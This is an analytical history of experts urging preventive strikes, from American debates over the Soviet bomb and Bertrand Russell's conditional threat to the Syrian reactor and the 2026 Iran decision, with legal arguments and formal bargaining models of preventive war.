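# Expert calls for preventive strikes: how leaders weighed them, from the atomic bomb to AI

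## Preventive strikes, their expert advocates and the kinds of evidence

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, made when the rival is not about to attack. Since 1945 scientists, generals, intelligence officials and scholars have urged their governments to launch such strikes, mostly against nuclear programmes, and some writers have recently proposed them against a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) programme. Vice-President Dick Cheney advised a strike in 2007, after the United States learned that Syria was secretly building a reactor with North Korean help. According to Cheney's memoir, as reported by CBS News, President George W. Bush then asked, "Does anyone here agree with the vice president?" and no one raised a hand. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, also says that Cheney was alone in his view and dates the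 meeting to 17 June, according to The Jewish Chronicle's summary of his book. The secretary of defence and the director of the CIA were at the meeting. Bush chose to put diplomatic pressure on Syria, and Israel bombed the reactor in September.

### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes preemptive from preventive strikes by what the attacker wants. A state that strikes preemptively would rather avoid war, but it believes its rival is about to attack and hopes to gain by moving first. In a preventive strike, the attacker could have peace for now but chooses force, on the reasoning "better now than later", because a later war or bargain would come on worse terms. Theorists trace that reasoning to the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

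Levy defines prevention narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Jonathan Renshon's broader definition includes any action to forestall a grave threat to national security, and even a loss of prestige can count as such a threat. Levy objects that such a broad definition makes causes harder to tell apart. That seems right, because a raid on a reactor and a war for reputation require quite different evidence. Levy is also wary of calling a whole war "preventive", because wars have several causes and he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was enough by itself.

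Advocates of prevention usually claim that their side has a window in which it can strike with bearable losses before the rival becomes too strong. The case for a strike then depends heavily on target coverage, the share of the programme's important sites that the attacker has found and can hit, and on delay, the time a strike adds before the rival gains the capability. Levy adds the risk of retaliation, and warns that the gain may be too brief to justify a strike if the rival can rebuild within a few years.

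An adviser who urges preemption needs evidence about the present, such as troop movements, while one who urges prevention has to defend several forecasts: the rival will get the weapon and exploit it, deterrence will fail, and bombing will gain more time than it loses. People often confuse the two. In the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute complained that officials and analysts talked of preemption, which is uncontroversial, when the real dispute was over prevention. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified papers, writes of a "preemptive strike" that American officials considered in 1964, though the strike was meant to stop China from getting the bomb.

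Governments have a legal reason to prefer the word preemption. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, states keep a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations", and must report their measures to the Security Council immediately. Read literally, the article leaves no room for striking first. Lawyers who disagree mostly cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned near Niagara Falls in 1837. Secretary of State Daniel Webster told the British minister in Washington that Britain could justify the raid only if its need to defend itself had been "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In the same letter, excerpted in *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), he also wanted proof that the attackers could not have waited for daylight. A strike on an army about to march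 might pass that test, but a strike on an unfinished reactor after months of cabinet debate plainly would not, because the government had time to deliberate.

Some lawyers read Webster less strictly. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* treats imminence as only one consideration within a broader test of necessity. Lawyers also disagree about terms. Some apply "anticipatory self-defence" to anything done before an attack, as *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* points out, while others apply it only to what Webster would have allowed. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat that is not imminent, so the legal objection is to a state using such force without that authorisation.

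Israel's army called its June 2025 attack on Iran "preemptive". The lawyer Marko Milanovic judged it almost certainly illegal, since no Iranian attack was under way or imminent. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* concedes that preventive self-defence is unlawful, the view the Security Council took of Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor. It defends the attack instead as an escalation within an armed conflict that Iran and its allied militias had been waging since October 2023. Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel's June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense* answers that the choice of nuclear facilities as targets shows a preventive purpose, and that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected such a broad notion of necessity. Israel sent its Article 51 letter on 17 June, four days after the attack began, and the United States sent one on 27 June,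 according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025).

Neither side of that exchange defends pure prevention as lawful, so a government that acts on preventive advice has a strong incentive to call it something else. In February 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the window argument to President Donald Trump's team, according to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*. He argued that Iran would use any delay to build missiles faster and to shield its nuclear programme from attack. Three weeks later, with the war under way, the White House spoke of an "imminent and direct threat", Fortune (2026) reported.

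### Experts and what they ask for

An expert advocate is someone whom a government or the public heeds on preventive strikes because of their technical, military, intelligence or scholarly standing, whether or not they hold office. Cheney is a borderline case because he had been secretary of defence, but in 2007 he argued as an elected politician, and the intelligence chiefs did not side with him. An advocate's expertise usually covers only part of the question. A physicist can estimate when a reactor will yield enough plutonium for a bomb, and a general can say which sites the bombers can reach, but neither has special knowledge of whether the attacked government would give in or start again underground.

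Experts also ask for different things, which later writers tend to conflate. Cheney made an unconditional call for attack. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a conditional threat that the Soviet Union must accept international control of atomic energy or face war. Russell could hope for compliance, but he had to accept war if the Soviets refused. He therefore belongs in this history, though it would be wrong to quote him as if he had wanted bombs dropped whether or not the Soviets complied.

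An adviser who requests a contingency plan commits to much less than one who recommends a strike, because armed forces plan for many wars that nobody recommends. The National Security Archive (2001), summarising newly declassified papers, reported that President John F. Kennedy's aides and CIA officials had discussed possible action against Chinese nuclear sites with senior officials from Taiwan. These discussions are evidence of serious interest, but they do not show that anyone had advised Kennedy to attack.

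An adviser's position can also change within weeks, so a quotation from a single meeting can be misleading. According to The Irish Times, Vice-President JD Vance wanted no strike on Iran in 2026, pressed for a limited one when he expected Trump to act anyway, and urged overwhelming force once a large campaign looked certain.

### What becomes of the advice

A leader may adopt an advocate's advice, or overrule it as Bush overruled Cheney. Superiors may discipline the advocate, as the US Air Force did in 1950 when it suspended General Orvil Anderson, commandant of its Air War College, after he talked to a reporter about bombing Soviet atomic sites. An opponent may persuade the advocate to change position. Or the question may lapse without a final decision, as roughly happened in 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson's advisers set aside a strike on China for the time being and China tested its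 bomb a month later.

Of these, conversion by argument is the hardest to document. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits a study that concluded a Chinese bomb would leave the basic military imbalance intact and require no change in American policy. It cites Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) for the study's immediate impact and its favourable reception by Secretary of State Dean Rusk. That reception shows that the argument reached the top of the State Department, but it doesn't show that it changed the mind of anyone who had wanted to bomb, and it is weak evidence that the study prevented a nuclear war.

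The main cases since 1945 are these:

| Case | Urged a strike | Opposed or doubted it | Decision-maker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1945–54 | General Orvil Anderson; the mathematician John von Neumann; Russell (conditional threat) | Officials who drafted the 1950 strategy paper NSC 68 | Truman, then Eisenhower | Both presidents rejected preventive war |
| Chinese bomb, 1963–64 | Kennedy and some advisers explored it | State Department planners | Kennedy, then Johnson | Advisers set it aside provisionally; China tested in October 1964 |
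| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Defence Minister Andrei Grechko, by a defector's account | General Nikolai Ogarkov, by the same account | Brezhnev and the Politburo | No strike; the two states opened talks |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Chief of staff Rafael Eitan; Ariel Sharon | The heads of Mossad and of military intelligence | Begin and his cabinet | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Cheney; Paul Wolfowitz; the former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack | Brent Scowcroft; 33 scholars of international relations | George W. Bush | Invasion; inspectors found no active nuclear programme |
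| North Korean missile, 2006 | William Perry and Ashton Carter (conditional threat) | Bush administration officials | George W. Bush | No strike; North Korea launched the missile |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Cheney | Bush's other senior advisers | George W. Bush | No US strike; Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Iran, 2026 | Netanyahu; Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth | Vance; CIA director John Ratcliffe, on regime change | Trump | Trump approved the attack on 27 February, eight months after a first US bombing |

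In 1981 and 2026, leaders wanted to strike and experts held back, a reversal of the usual roles. Menachem Begin went ahead in 1981 against the advice of his intelligence chiefs. In 2026, according to The Irish Times, American intelligence officials judged Netanyahu's hopes of an uprising and a new government to be detached from reality, and Ratcliffe called them "farcical". Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* treats the episode as expert warning that a president heard and discarded. That account fits the hope of regime change better than the whole decision, because the same officials thought the United States could kill Iran's leader and cripple its forces, and Trump said his choice did not depend on the rest. General Dan Caine, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, laid out grave risks but declined to recommend anything, so counting him as an opponent would be a guess about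 his private views.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Papers written at the time are the best protection against hindsight, though each writer recorded what concerned him. On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy and CIA director John McCone met over lunch. McCone dictated his account, *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964), two days later, and it begins with the need for a U-2 spy flight over the Chinese test site. Bundy's memorandum, dated 15 September, shows that the administration had provisionally ruled out a strike. The National Security Archive could not determine whether Rusk ever discussed the Chinese bomb in substance with the Soviet ambassador.

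Such papers are also released late. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reported on documents released in 1998, thirty-four years after the decision. On the same timetable, the minutes of February 2026 would be released around 2060. Release also doesn't settle every argument. Historians still disagree over whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind when he had the diplomat W. Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about a Chinese bomb.

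Memoirs fill the gap sooner, but their writers have reputations to protect. The Syrian case has unusually many. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, compared the memoirs of Bush and Cheney with what the journalist Bob Woodward had learned from the strike's opponents, and concluded that Woodward's version only made the events more puzzling. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), who had taken part as officials, called Woodward's version revisionist and misleading. Michael Hayden, the CIA director at the time, gave his side to Ynetnews when his own memoir came out.

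Some of this is still well supported. Cheney and Abrams agree that Cheney stood alone, and Hayden and Defence Secretary Robert Gates both told the Council on Foreign Relations that the building was almost certainly a reactor. The best alternative explanation Hayden's analysts could devise was that it was a fake reactor. Each adviser's reasons for saying no are much less certain. They all wrote after Israel had bombed the reactor and Syria had not retaliated, which made caution look more timid than it can have looked in June 2007.

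The evidence on recent decisions is mostly journalism. The fullest account of the 2026 debate rests on anonymous interviews for a book, and officials who talk after a war has gone badly have good reason to recall their doubts. The *Just Security* essay on warning relies on the same reporting, so it is not independent confirmation, and its author acknowledges that the public record is incomplete. New reporting is still adding to that record. The April account does not include Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, in the small group that planned the war. In August, The Express Tribune's *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026) carried a report that she had warned Trump that killing Iran's leader could bring a hard-line successor and close the Strait of Hormuz. Both accounts may be true, but a history based only on the April one would leave out her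 reported warning.

Other kinds of evidence do not depend on witnesses. A formal model can show which beliefs would make a strike rational, but not whether any leader held them. The later history of a programme helps researchers judge forecasts about it, but they cannot observe the same programme both with and without a strike. Statistical studies cover more cases but use cruder measures. Levy notes that the standard indices of national power miss the sudden jumps that prompt preventive thinking, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway or Iraq's nuclear programme. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of advice by varying it at random, but the participants will not have to live with the consequences of a war.

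The choice of cases is a problem for all of these methods. Writers return to decisions that led to an attack or left memorable quotes from a general, while a proposal that a staff officer rejected in its first week leaves almost no record. Little has been written about shifts of power that no one tried to stop by force, such as the one between Britain and the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, which Levy cites. Anyone who counts only the famous calls for attack will overestimate how often a rival's rise produces them. Most of the open archives are also American, and outsiders' knowledge of the argument inside the Soviet leadership in 1969 relies heavily on one defector's memoir.

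## What formal models say about striking a rising rival

War destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division of the stakes should always leave both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to settle on one, even when their leaders are rational and agree about who would win. One of his answers is the commitment problem, and later models of preventive war build on it.

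### Fearon's condition

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 each year, such as territory or influence, that they can divide in any proportion. Every year A demands a share, and B accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ this year, rises to p₂ next year and stays there. War reduces B's payoff by a one-off amount c, and both states value next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's.

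If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If B waits, A will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ) every year from next year on, which leaves B just willing to accept. The most A can offer in compensation is everything this year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ))/(1 − δ)

Setting the first expression above the second and cancelling terms gives Fearon's condition for a preventive war:

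δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the growth in A's power, and the right side is B's losses from fighting, scaled down because B suffers them once while the stakes last forever.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, has a version that is easier to use. War destroys a fraction d of the stakes, the rising state's chance of winning grows by Δ, and the declining state makes the offers. If both are patient enough, the declining state attacks when

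Δ(1 − d) > d

In words, the shift in power, applied to what a war would leave standing, has to exceed what the war would destroy.

In one example, the rising state's chance of winning a war will go from 30 to 70 per cent next year, and war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, which are worth 1 a year. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 0.8, worth an average of 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising state could get 0.56 a year by fighting next year and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state 0.44. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, war now is worth 11.2 in total to the declining state, while waiting is worth only 9.4, even if it receives all the stakes in the first year. If the rising state's chance will only reach 40 per cent, waiting is worth 13.9 and the declining state keeps the peace. It prefers war once the shift exceeds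 about 28 percentage points.

Both states would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35 than with the war in the first case, where fighting now gives them only 0.56 and 0.24. But the declining state knows that the rising state would abandon that split a year later.

In Fearon's version, a much smaller shift in power leads to war. With the same starting odds and the same δ, and with B's losses from war equal to a fifth of everything at stake, a rise from 30 to 33 per cent is enough for B to attack. The models differ because Fearon's rising state makes every demand and takes all the gains from peace, so B loses them whether it fights or not, while Powell's declining state keeps those gains as long as it avoids war. An adviser who expects an armed rival to dictate terms will therefore favour war in response to quite small shifts in power. Counting warheads cannot settle whether that expectation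 is right, because it is a political forecast.

In both versions, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked or think its rival unusually aggressive. Fearon's example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

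By the same logic, a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength to reduce its rival's incentive to strike, and Fearon reads the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for an equivalent for advanced AI, asking how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were sure they would be trampled, but that partial reassurance might be enough for uncertain adversaries.

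### Hidden programmes and uncertain progress

In Fearon's model, B knows exactly how strong A will become. When states must instead estimate future power from past and present capabilities, as in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Leaders may also fail to see a shift in power coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss a decisive AI advantage as science fiction, which would make a preventive war over it less likely.

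Unlike economic growth, a nuclear programme starts with a government's decision. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models that decision. If an adversary can see the investment, the model predicts peace, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment large enough to justify one. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to present its new weapon as an accomplished fact. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

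That evidence can be weak, as a simple example shows. Suppose a war would do the adversary 10 units of harm and a successful hidden programme would do it 50. It should then strike whenever it thinks a programme is more than 20 per cent likely. At that threshold, four strikes in five would hit a state that was building nothing. If better bombers halve the harm from the war, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Iraq in 2003 is the obvious test case.

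More information does not always prevent war. Powell points to Britain in the late 1930s, which moved towards war because it grew more certain that Hitler wanted more than it would ever concede. In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency keeps the peace because it comes early enough to deter the investment.

More often, the watching state knows that a programme exists but not how far it has got. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models such a programme in two stages. Each year the programme has some chance of moving from the first stage to the second, or from the second to a bomb. The watching state sometimes gets intelligence about which stage the programme has reached, and it would learn immediately of a finished bomb. The model assumes that the two sides have no deal, and the watching state attacks if it learns that the programme is in the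 second stage.

Without fresh intelligence, the watcher's suspicion grows, though not always to certainty. If a programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of reaching the second stage, and a 20 per cent chance each year of finishing a bomb from there, Bas and Coe's formula gives an 8 per cent probability that it is in the second stage after one year without news, 26 per cent after five and 36 per cent after ten. The probability never passes 44 per cent, because a programme that had been in the second stage for long would probably have produced a bomb by now. A watcher who attacks when the probability reaches 30 per cent will do so after seven years without news, when there is still an almost 70 per cent chance that the programme is in its first stage. Bas and Coe call an attack on a first-stage programme a mistaken war, even if the watcher reasoned correctly.

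Some of the results are counterintuitive. A state that can finish its bomb much faster will often be less likely to get one, because the state watching it more than makes up for the speed by attacking earlier. Conversely, slowing a programme down may make the watcher wait long enough for the programme to succeed. Better monitoring generally reduces mistaken wars, but it can either increase or reduce the spread of weapons. A watcher that can clearly see a programme's progress attacks if it has reached the second stage, but is reassured and waits longer if it is still in the first.

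Bas and Coe also compared the model with the historical record, counting a programme as near success when the low end of the American estimate of the time left to a bomb was four years or less. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, their data contain 219 cases, and attacks came in about 6 per cent of those near success and 1.9 per cent of the others. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when success looked near. These results support the claim about timing, but about 94 per cent of the near-success cases passed without an attack, so an estimate that a rival is close to a bomb is a poor predictor of war. The coding also takes some guesswork, because Bas and Coe had no estimates from potential attackers other than the United States, and for Libya and Iran after 2000 they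 had to assume that governments had seriously considered strikes. Dropping those cases did not change the pattern.

In a later article, Bas and Coe ask when a deal can replace an attack. They find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow, and that it is most likely early in a programme or when success seems near. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse the early deal and continue its programme.

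### A calculation for a single strike

In Fearon's, Powell's and Bas and Coe's models, war settles the matter for good. That fits a conquest better than an air raid, after which the rival can rebuild. For a raid, a cruder calculation is closer to what advisers actually dispute:

net lives saved = harm per year × (probability × coverage × delay − chance of hardening × extra years) − cost

"Probability" is the chance that the rival, left alone, would get the weapon and be dangerous with it. "Hardening" means the strike makes the rival more determined, which adds years in which it is armed. The figures below are invented, but neither column is absurd. In 1964, American officials estimated that bombing would set China back four to five years, which is close to the advocate's figure for delay.

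| Term | Advocate | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the threat is real | 90% | 60% |
| Target coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Delay at full coverage | 5 years | 3 years |
| Harm from each year of an armed rival | 20,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
| Cost of the strike and retaliation | 20,000 deaths | 30,000 deaths |
| Chance that the strike hardens resolve | 10% | 40% |
| Extra armed years if it does | 5 | 5 |
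| **Net years gained** | **3.55** | **−0.92** |
| **Net lives saved** | **51,000** | **−39,200** |

To estimate harm, the advocate assumes a 1 per cent annual chance of a nuclear war that kills two million people, and the opponent assumes half that chance.

Replacing just one of the advocate's figures with the opponent's never reverses the advocate's answer. Halving the harm reduces the number of lives saved the most, to 15,500. The chance of hardening matters most in combination with other changes. At 40 per cent, it reverses the answer when combined with any one of the opponent's figures for probability, coverage or delay.

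On the opponent's figures, the strike loses time on balance, so it would be a mistake even if retaliation did no damage. Doubling the harm from the rival's weapon worsens the result to −48,400, because a more dangerous weapon makes the lost time more harmful. An advocate therefore won't win over this opponent by describing the horrors of a nuclear-armed rival, because they disagree about whether the strike gains time.

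The formula overstates the benefit of a strike in at least one respect. It assumes that 90 per cent coverage achieves 90 per cent of the delay, but a rival that keeps its one hidden plant for making bomb fuel may lose very little time. Errors in estimating the terms also tend to occur together, since an intelligence service that has misjudged whether a programme exists has probably misjudged where it is.

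### Repeated strikes

A strike that only delays a rival's programme postpones the decision about how to deal with it. In their data, Bas and Coe treated Iraq's programme after Israel's 1981 strike as a new episode, starting from the first stage. Israel, or someone else, then had to start watching again.

The next strike is likely to be harder, because the rival has learned to bury and scatter its sites. If the advocate's coverage falls to 60 per cent and the delay to three years, with the other figures unchanged, the second strike saves only 2,400 lives on balance. If coverage then drops to 40 per cent, a third strike takes 8,400 more lives than it saves. The two worthwhile strikes together gain fewer than five years, so the advocate needs to explain what will happen in that time, such as a change of government, a deal or better defences.

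The rival can also work out whether each strike would be worth making. If it sees that a third would not be, it has a reason to endure the first two rather than give up. It might give up if the attacker could commit to striking every time, but that is also a commitment problem, this time on the attacker's side. Fearon notes a version of this problem in his model, where a declining state that could commit to fighting later would keep its bargaining power and have no need to fight now.

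### What the models leave out

Fearon assumes that each state is a single rational actor, but says that domestic politics and irrationality may matter as much in practice. A real leader hears several advisers, and the decision can depend on how the leader combines their advice. Averaging each term across the table's two columns and then calculating the result gives a net loss of 10,000 lives from a strike, while averaging the two columns' final results gives a net saving of 5,900. Neither method is obviously right, and I know of no record of a leader choosing between them.

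Domestic politics can cause a war even when the balance of power between two countries is not changing. Powell models a governing faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Suppose the state has an 80 per cent chance of victory, war destroys a fifth of the stakes, and the faction out of power always gets a fifth of whatever the state holds. The governing faction has an even chance of staying in office in peacetime and an 80 per cent chance after a victory. Any settlement giving the state between 64 and 84 per cent of the stakes would be better than war for both countries. But the faction would accept peace only if the state got at least 87 per cent, so it fights.

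The calculation also leaves out moral limits. It subtracts the people a strike would kill from those it might save, without considering that the first group's deaths are certain and that many of them are innocent. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill people over a danger that may never arise would reject the strike whatever numbers went into the table, and a better estimate of coverage would not change that.

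## The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Secretary of War Henry Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, had warned Harry Truman in April 1945 that the monopoly would not last. He wrote that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that scientists in many countries already understood parts of the process. Anyone who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb needed to know how many years that left.

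American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb ranged from three years to twenty. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and the chemist James Conant thought a capable rival could catch up in three or four. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need as many as twenty, partly because he believed the United States and Britain controlled the good uranium ore. By 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable.

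The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, while American scientists were examining the fallout, the CIA circulated an estimate that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Groves had underestimated the poorer ore in Central Asia and the mines of eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Washington did not yet know how much the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow from the Manhattan Project. A president who relied on the CIA's estimate and planned a strike for 1951 would have acted two years too late.

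### Groves and the Bikini evaluators

In January 1946 Groves wrote a memorandum on how atomic weapons would change the army. He argued that if the United States were realistic, it would let no foreign power make or own such weapons unless that power was a firm ally that Americans trusted absolutely. If any other country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves was complaining that the country was too idealistic to follow this rule, though writers often cite the memorandum as the first official call for a preventive strike. It is the first document listed in the US State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. Groves named no target or date, and he had little reason to, because he expected the Soviet programme to take twenty years.

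In late 1945, Bush and Groves were also working on the alternative, international control. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, they considered "what do we do with our bombs in the meantime" while talks went on. Their tentative answer assumed that the country would keep making at least the explosive material, which could later fuel power stations. Time reported that Groves told a Senate committee that control would require inspectors who could "nose into everyone's business throughout the world". In 1946 guidance that the US State Department later published, the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no realistic system of inspection yet, but wanted every effort made to find one because otherwise there would be an arms race.

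A board led by the physicist Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll and made a bolder proposal. In its final report of December 1947, it called for the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and to be ready to take the offensive before an enemy could do significant damage. The historian and army officer Gian Gentile quotes the report in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000).

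The Joint Chiefs did not argue against this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that Truman would notice them, and wrote that such a change was a political decision for him. Defence Secretary James Forrestal added a letter about a possible law that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. The order would come before any such attack, and Gentile takes the word "retaliation" as a hedge. Truman never asked Congress for such a law. The distribution list on the National Security Archive's copy of the file includes General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, so the argument probably reached him five years before he became president.

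### What Russell proposed

Bertrand Russell, a famous philosopher, had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but he did not oppose all wars. He wanted a world government with an overwhelming armed force, and he regarded Stalin's Soviet Union as the main obstacle to it. In an October 1945 article, he proposed that the United States lead a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets refused after time for reflection, he wrote, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find".

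After the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, Russell made Soviet acceptance of it his central demand. In a 1947 speech, he said it was "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way if the rest of the world was prepared to go to war over the issue. He argued that if it refused and war came soon, the Soviets would still have no atomic bombs, and the war might end quickly enough to spare the world complete destruction.

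In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, the philosopher Ray Perkins (1994) separates three positions that Russell's critics had conflated: calling for war outright, calling for a threat of war while believing that the Soviets will probably comply, and calling for the threat while believing that they probably won't. Perkins finds that Russell, in all his public statements from 1945 to 1947, called for a threat that he expected to work. Privately, Russell had also considered outright war. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, and that this was "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". His article about the casus belli came out seven weeks later.

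Russell lost confidence in the threat of war in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan. In March he still wanted the threat made, but had "no opinion" on whether it would succeed. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, that "Communism must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected such a war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" and still thought it worthwhile, but he hoped he was wrong about the Russians. Perkins knows of no other statement in which Russell supported a threat that he expected to fail.

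The public row came from a talk at Westminster School in London that November. Russell advised strengthening the Western alliance and hoping that the Russians would see they could not win a war. Someone then asked about Britain's chances of surviving one. Russell replied that if "the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", there would be war before Russia had atomic bombs, war afterwards with frightful carnage, or submission. He dismissed submission, and said that the choice between the two wars was clear to him. Newspapers reported a call to attack. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, was a pupil in the audience, and in 2001 he recalled that Russell had advocated a nuclear first strike on humanitarian grounds. Lawson's memory had dropped the condition. Russell cared enough about it to have those words set in italics when the talk was printed, according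 to the philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*

### The argument in the Russell journal

Perkins and Blitz both published in *Russell*, a journal devoted to the philosopher's work, and Perkins was replying to an earlier article there by Douglas Lackey. Lackey thought the condition made almost no difference. He argued that no government will accept an ultimatum that requires it to give up its state's sovereignty, so whoever issues one is really calling for war. Perkins answered that Russell demanded only that the Soviet Union give up the right to arm and make war, and that it could have remained socialist.

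Blitz denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war in any sense. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect of a possible death penalty to get a confession. He contrasts this with a prosecutor who demands the penalty after the verdict, when the prisoner can no longer do anything to satisfy her. On this view, the likelihood of compliance doesn't affect what kind of proposal Russell made. Perkins thinks it matters a great deal morally, because a person who expects the other side to give in does not expect to cause a war.

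Perkins and Blitz are right that Russell's public statements took the form of conditional threats. But his beliefs made Soviet compliance less important to his case than either of them allows. In the early 1950s he put the chances of war at six to four. If waiting carries a 60 per cent chance of a great war, starting a smaller war now does less expected harm as long as it would be less than 60 per cent as destructive as the great one, even if the threat is certain to fail. Russell thought the smaller war would be far less destructive than that. So he could stop believing the Soviets would comply, as the letter to Marseille shows, and still reach the same conclusion.

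Russell's argument depended on the assumption that an early war would be short. Lackey pointed out that Russell was misinformed about this, and Perkins concedes the point.

In 1947, George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing Soviet expansion, warned that threatening gestures could make it impossible for the Kremlin to back down, even when backing down was the sensible choice. If so, a public ultimatum would make the Soviet compliance Russell hoped for less likely. Blitz, who defends Russell on most points, calls Russell's failure to engage with Kennan a weakness.

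### Denials, an admission and a change of mind

A week after the Westminster talk, Russell accurately denied having urged immediate war. In his Nobel lecture of December 1950, he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. A few months later, in a letter to the *New Statesman*, he acknowledged that he had once thought threats might persuade the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention".

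Marseille then published the letter of May 1948. When the BBC's John Freeman asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He then described a threat rather than an attack, but added that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have the bluff called. Soon afterwards he explained that he had "completely forgotten" his old views when he denied them in 1953.

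That explanation is hard to believe, because Russell's 1953 denial referred readers to the *New Statesman* letter, which contains the admission. Perkins suspects that Russell did forget the letter to Marseille, and that once it came out he preferred to confess to a bad memory and a milder position, since the letter could have hurt his standing as a leader of the peace movement. Blitz gives more weight to Russell's exasperation and the ambiguity of the word "advocate". Two of Russell's biographers, Ronald Clark and Ray Monk, think he was trying to hide his past. No one can know his private motives, but Perkins's account fits the dates best.

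Russell changed his policy because a short war against an enemy without atomic bombs became impossible in 1949, and the hydrogen bomb then convinced him that any great war might end the human race. In 1954 he wrote that people who still advocated war were living in "a fool's paradise". But he never decided that the threat had been wrong when he made it. In the last volume of his autobiography (1969), he still maintained that the world might have avoided the evils of the Cold War if the United States had taken his advice in 1948.

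### Von Neumann's one o'clock

The most quoted sentence in favour of preventive war, which writers on AI still repeat, is attributed to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and worked on the plutonium bomb. He supposedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and then asked why anyone would wait until five o'clock instead of bombing at one.

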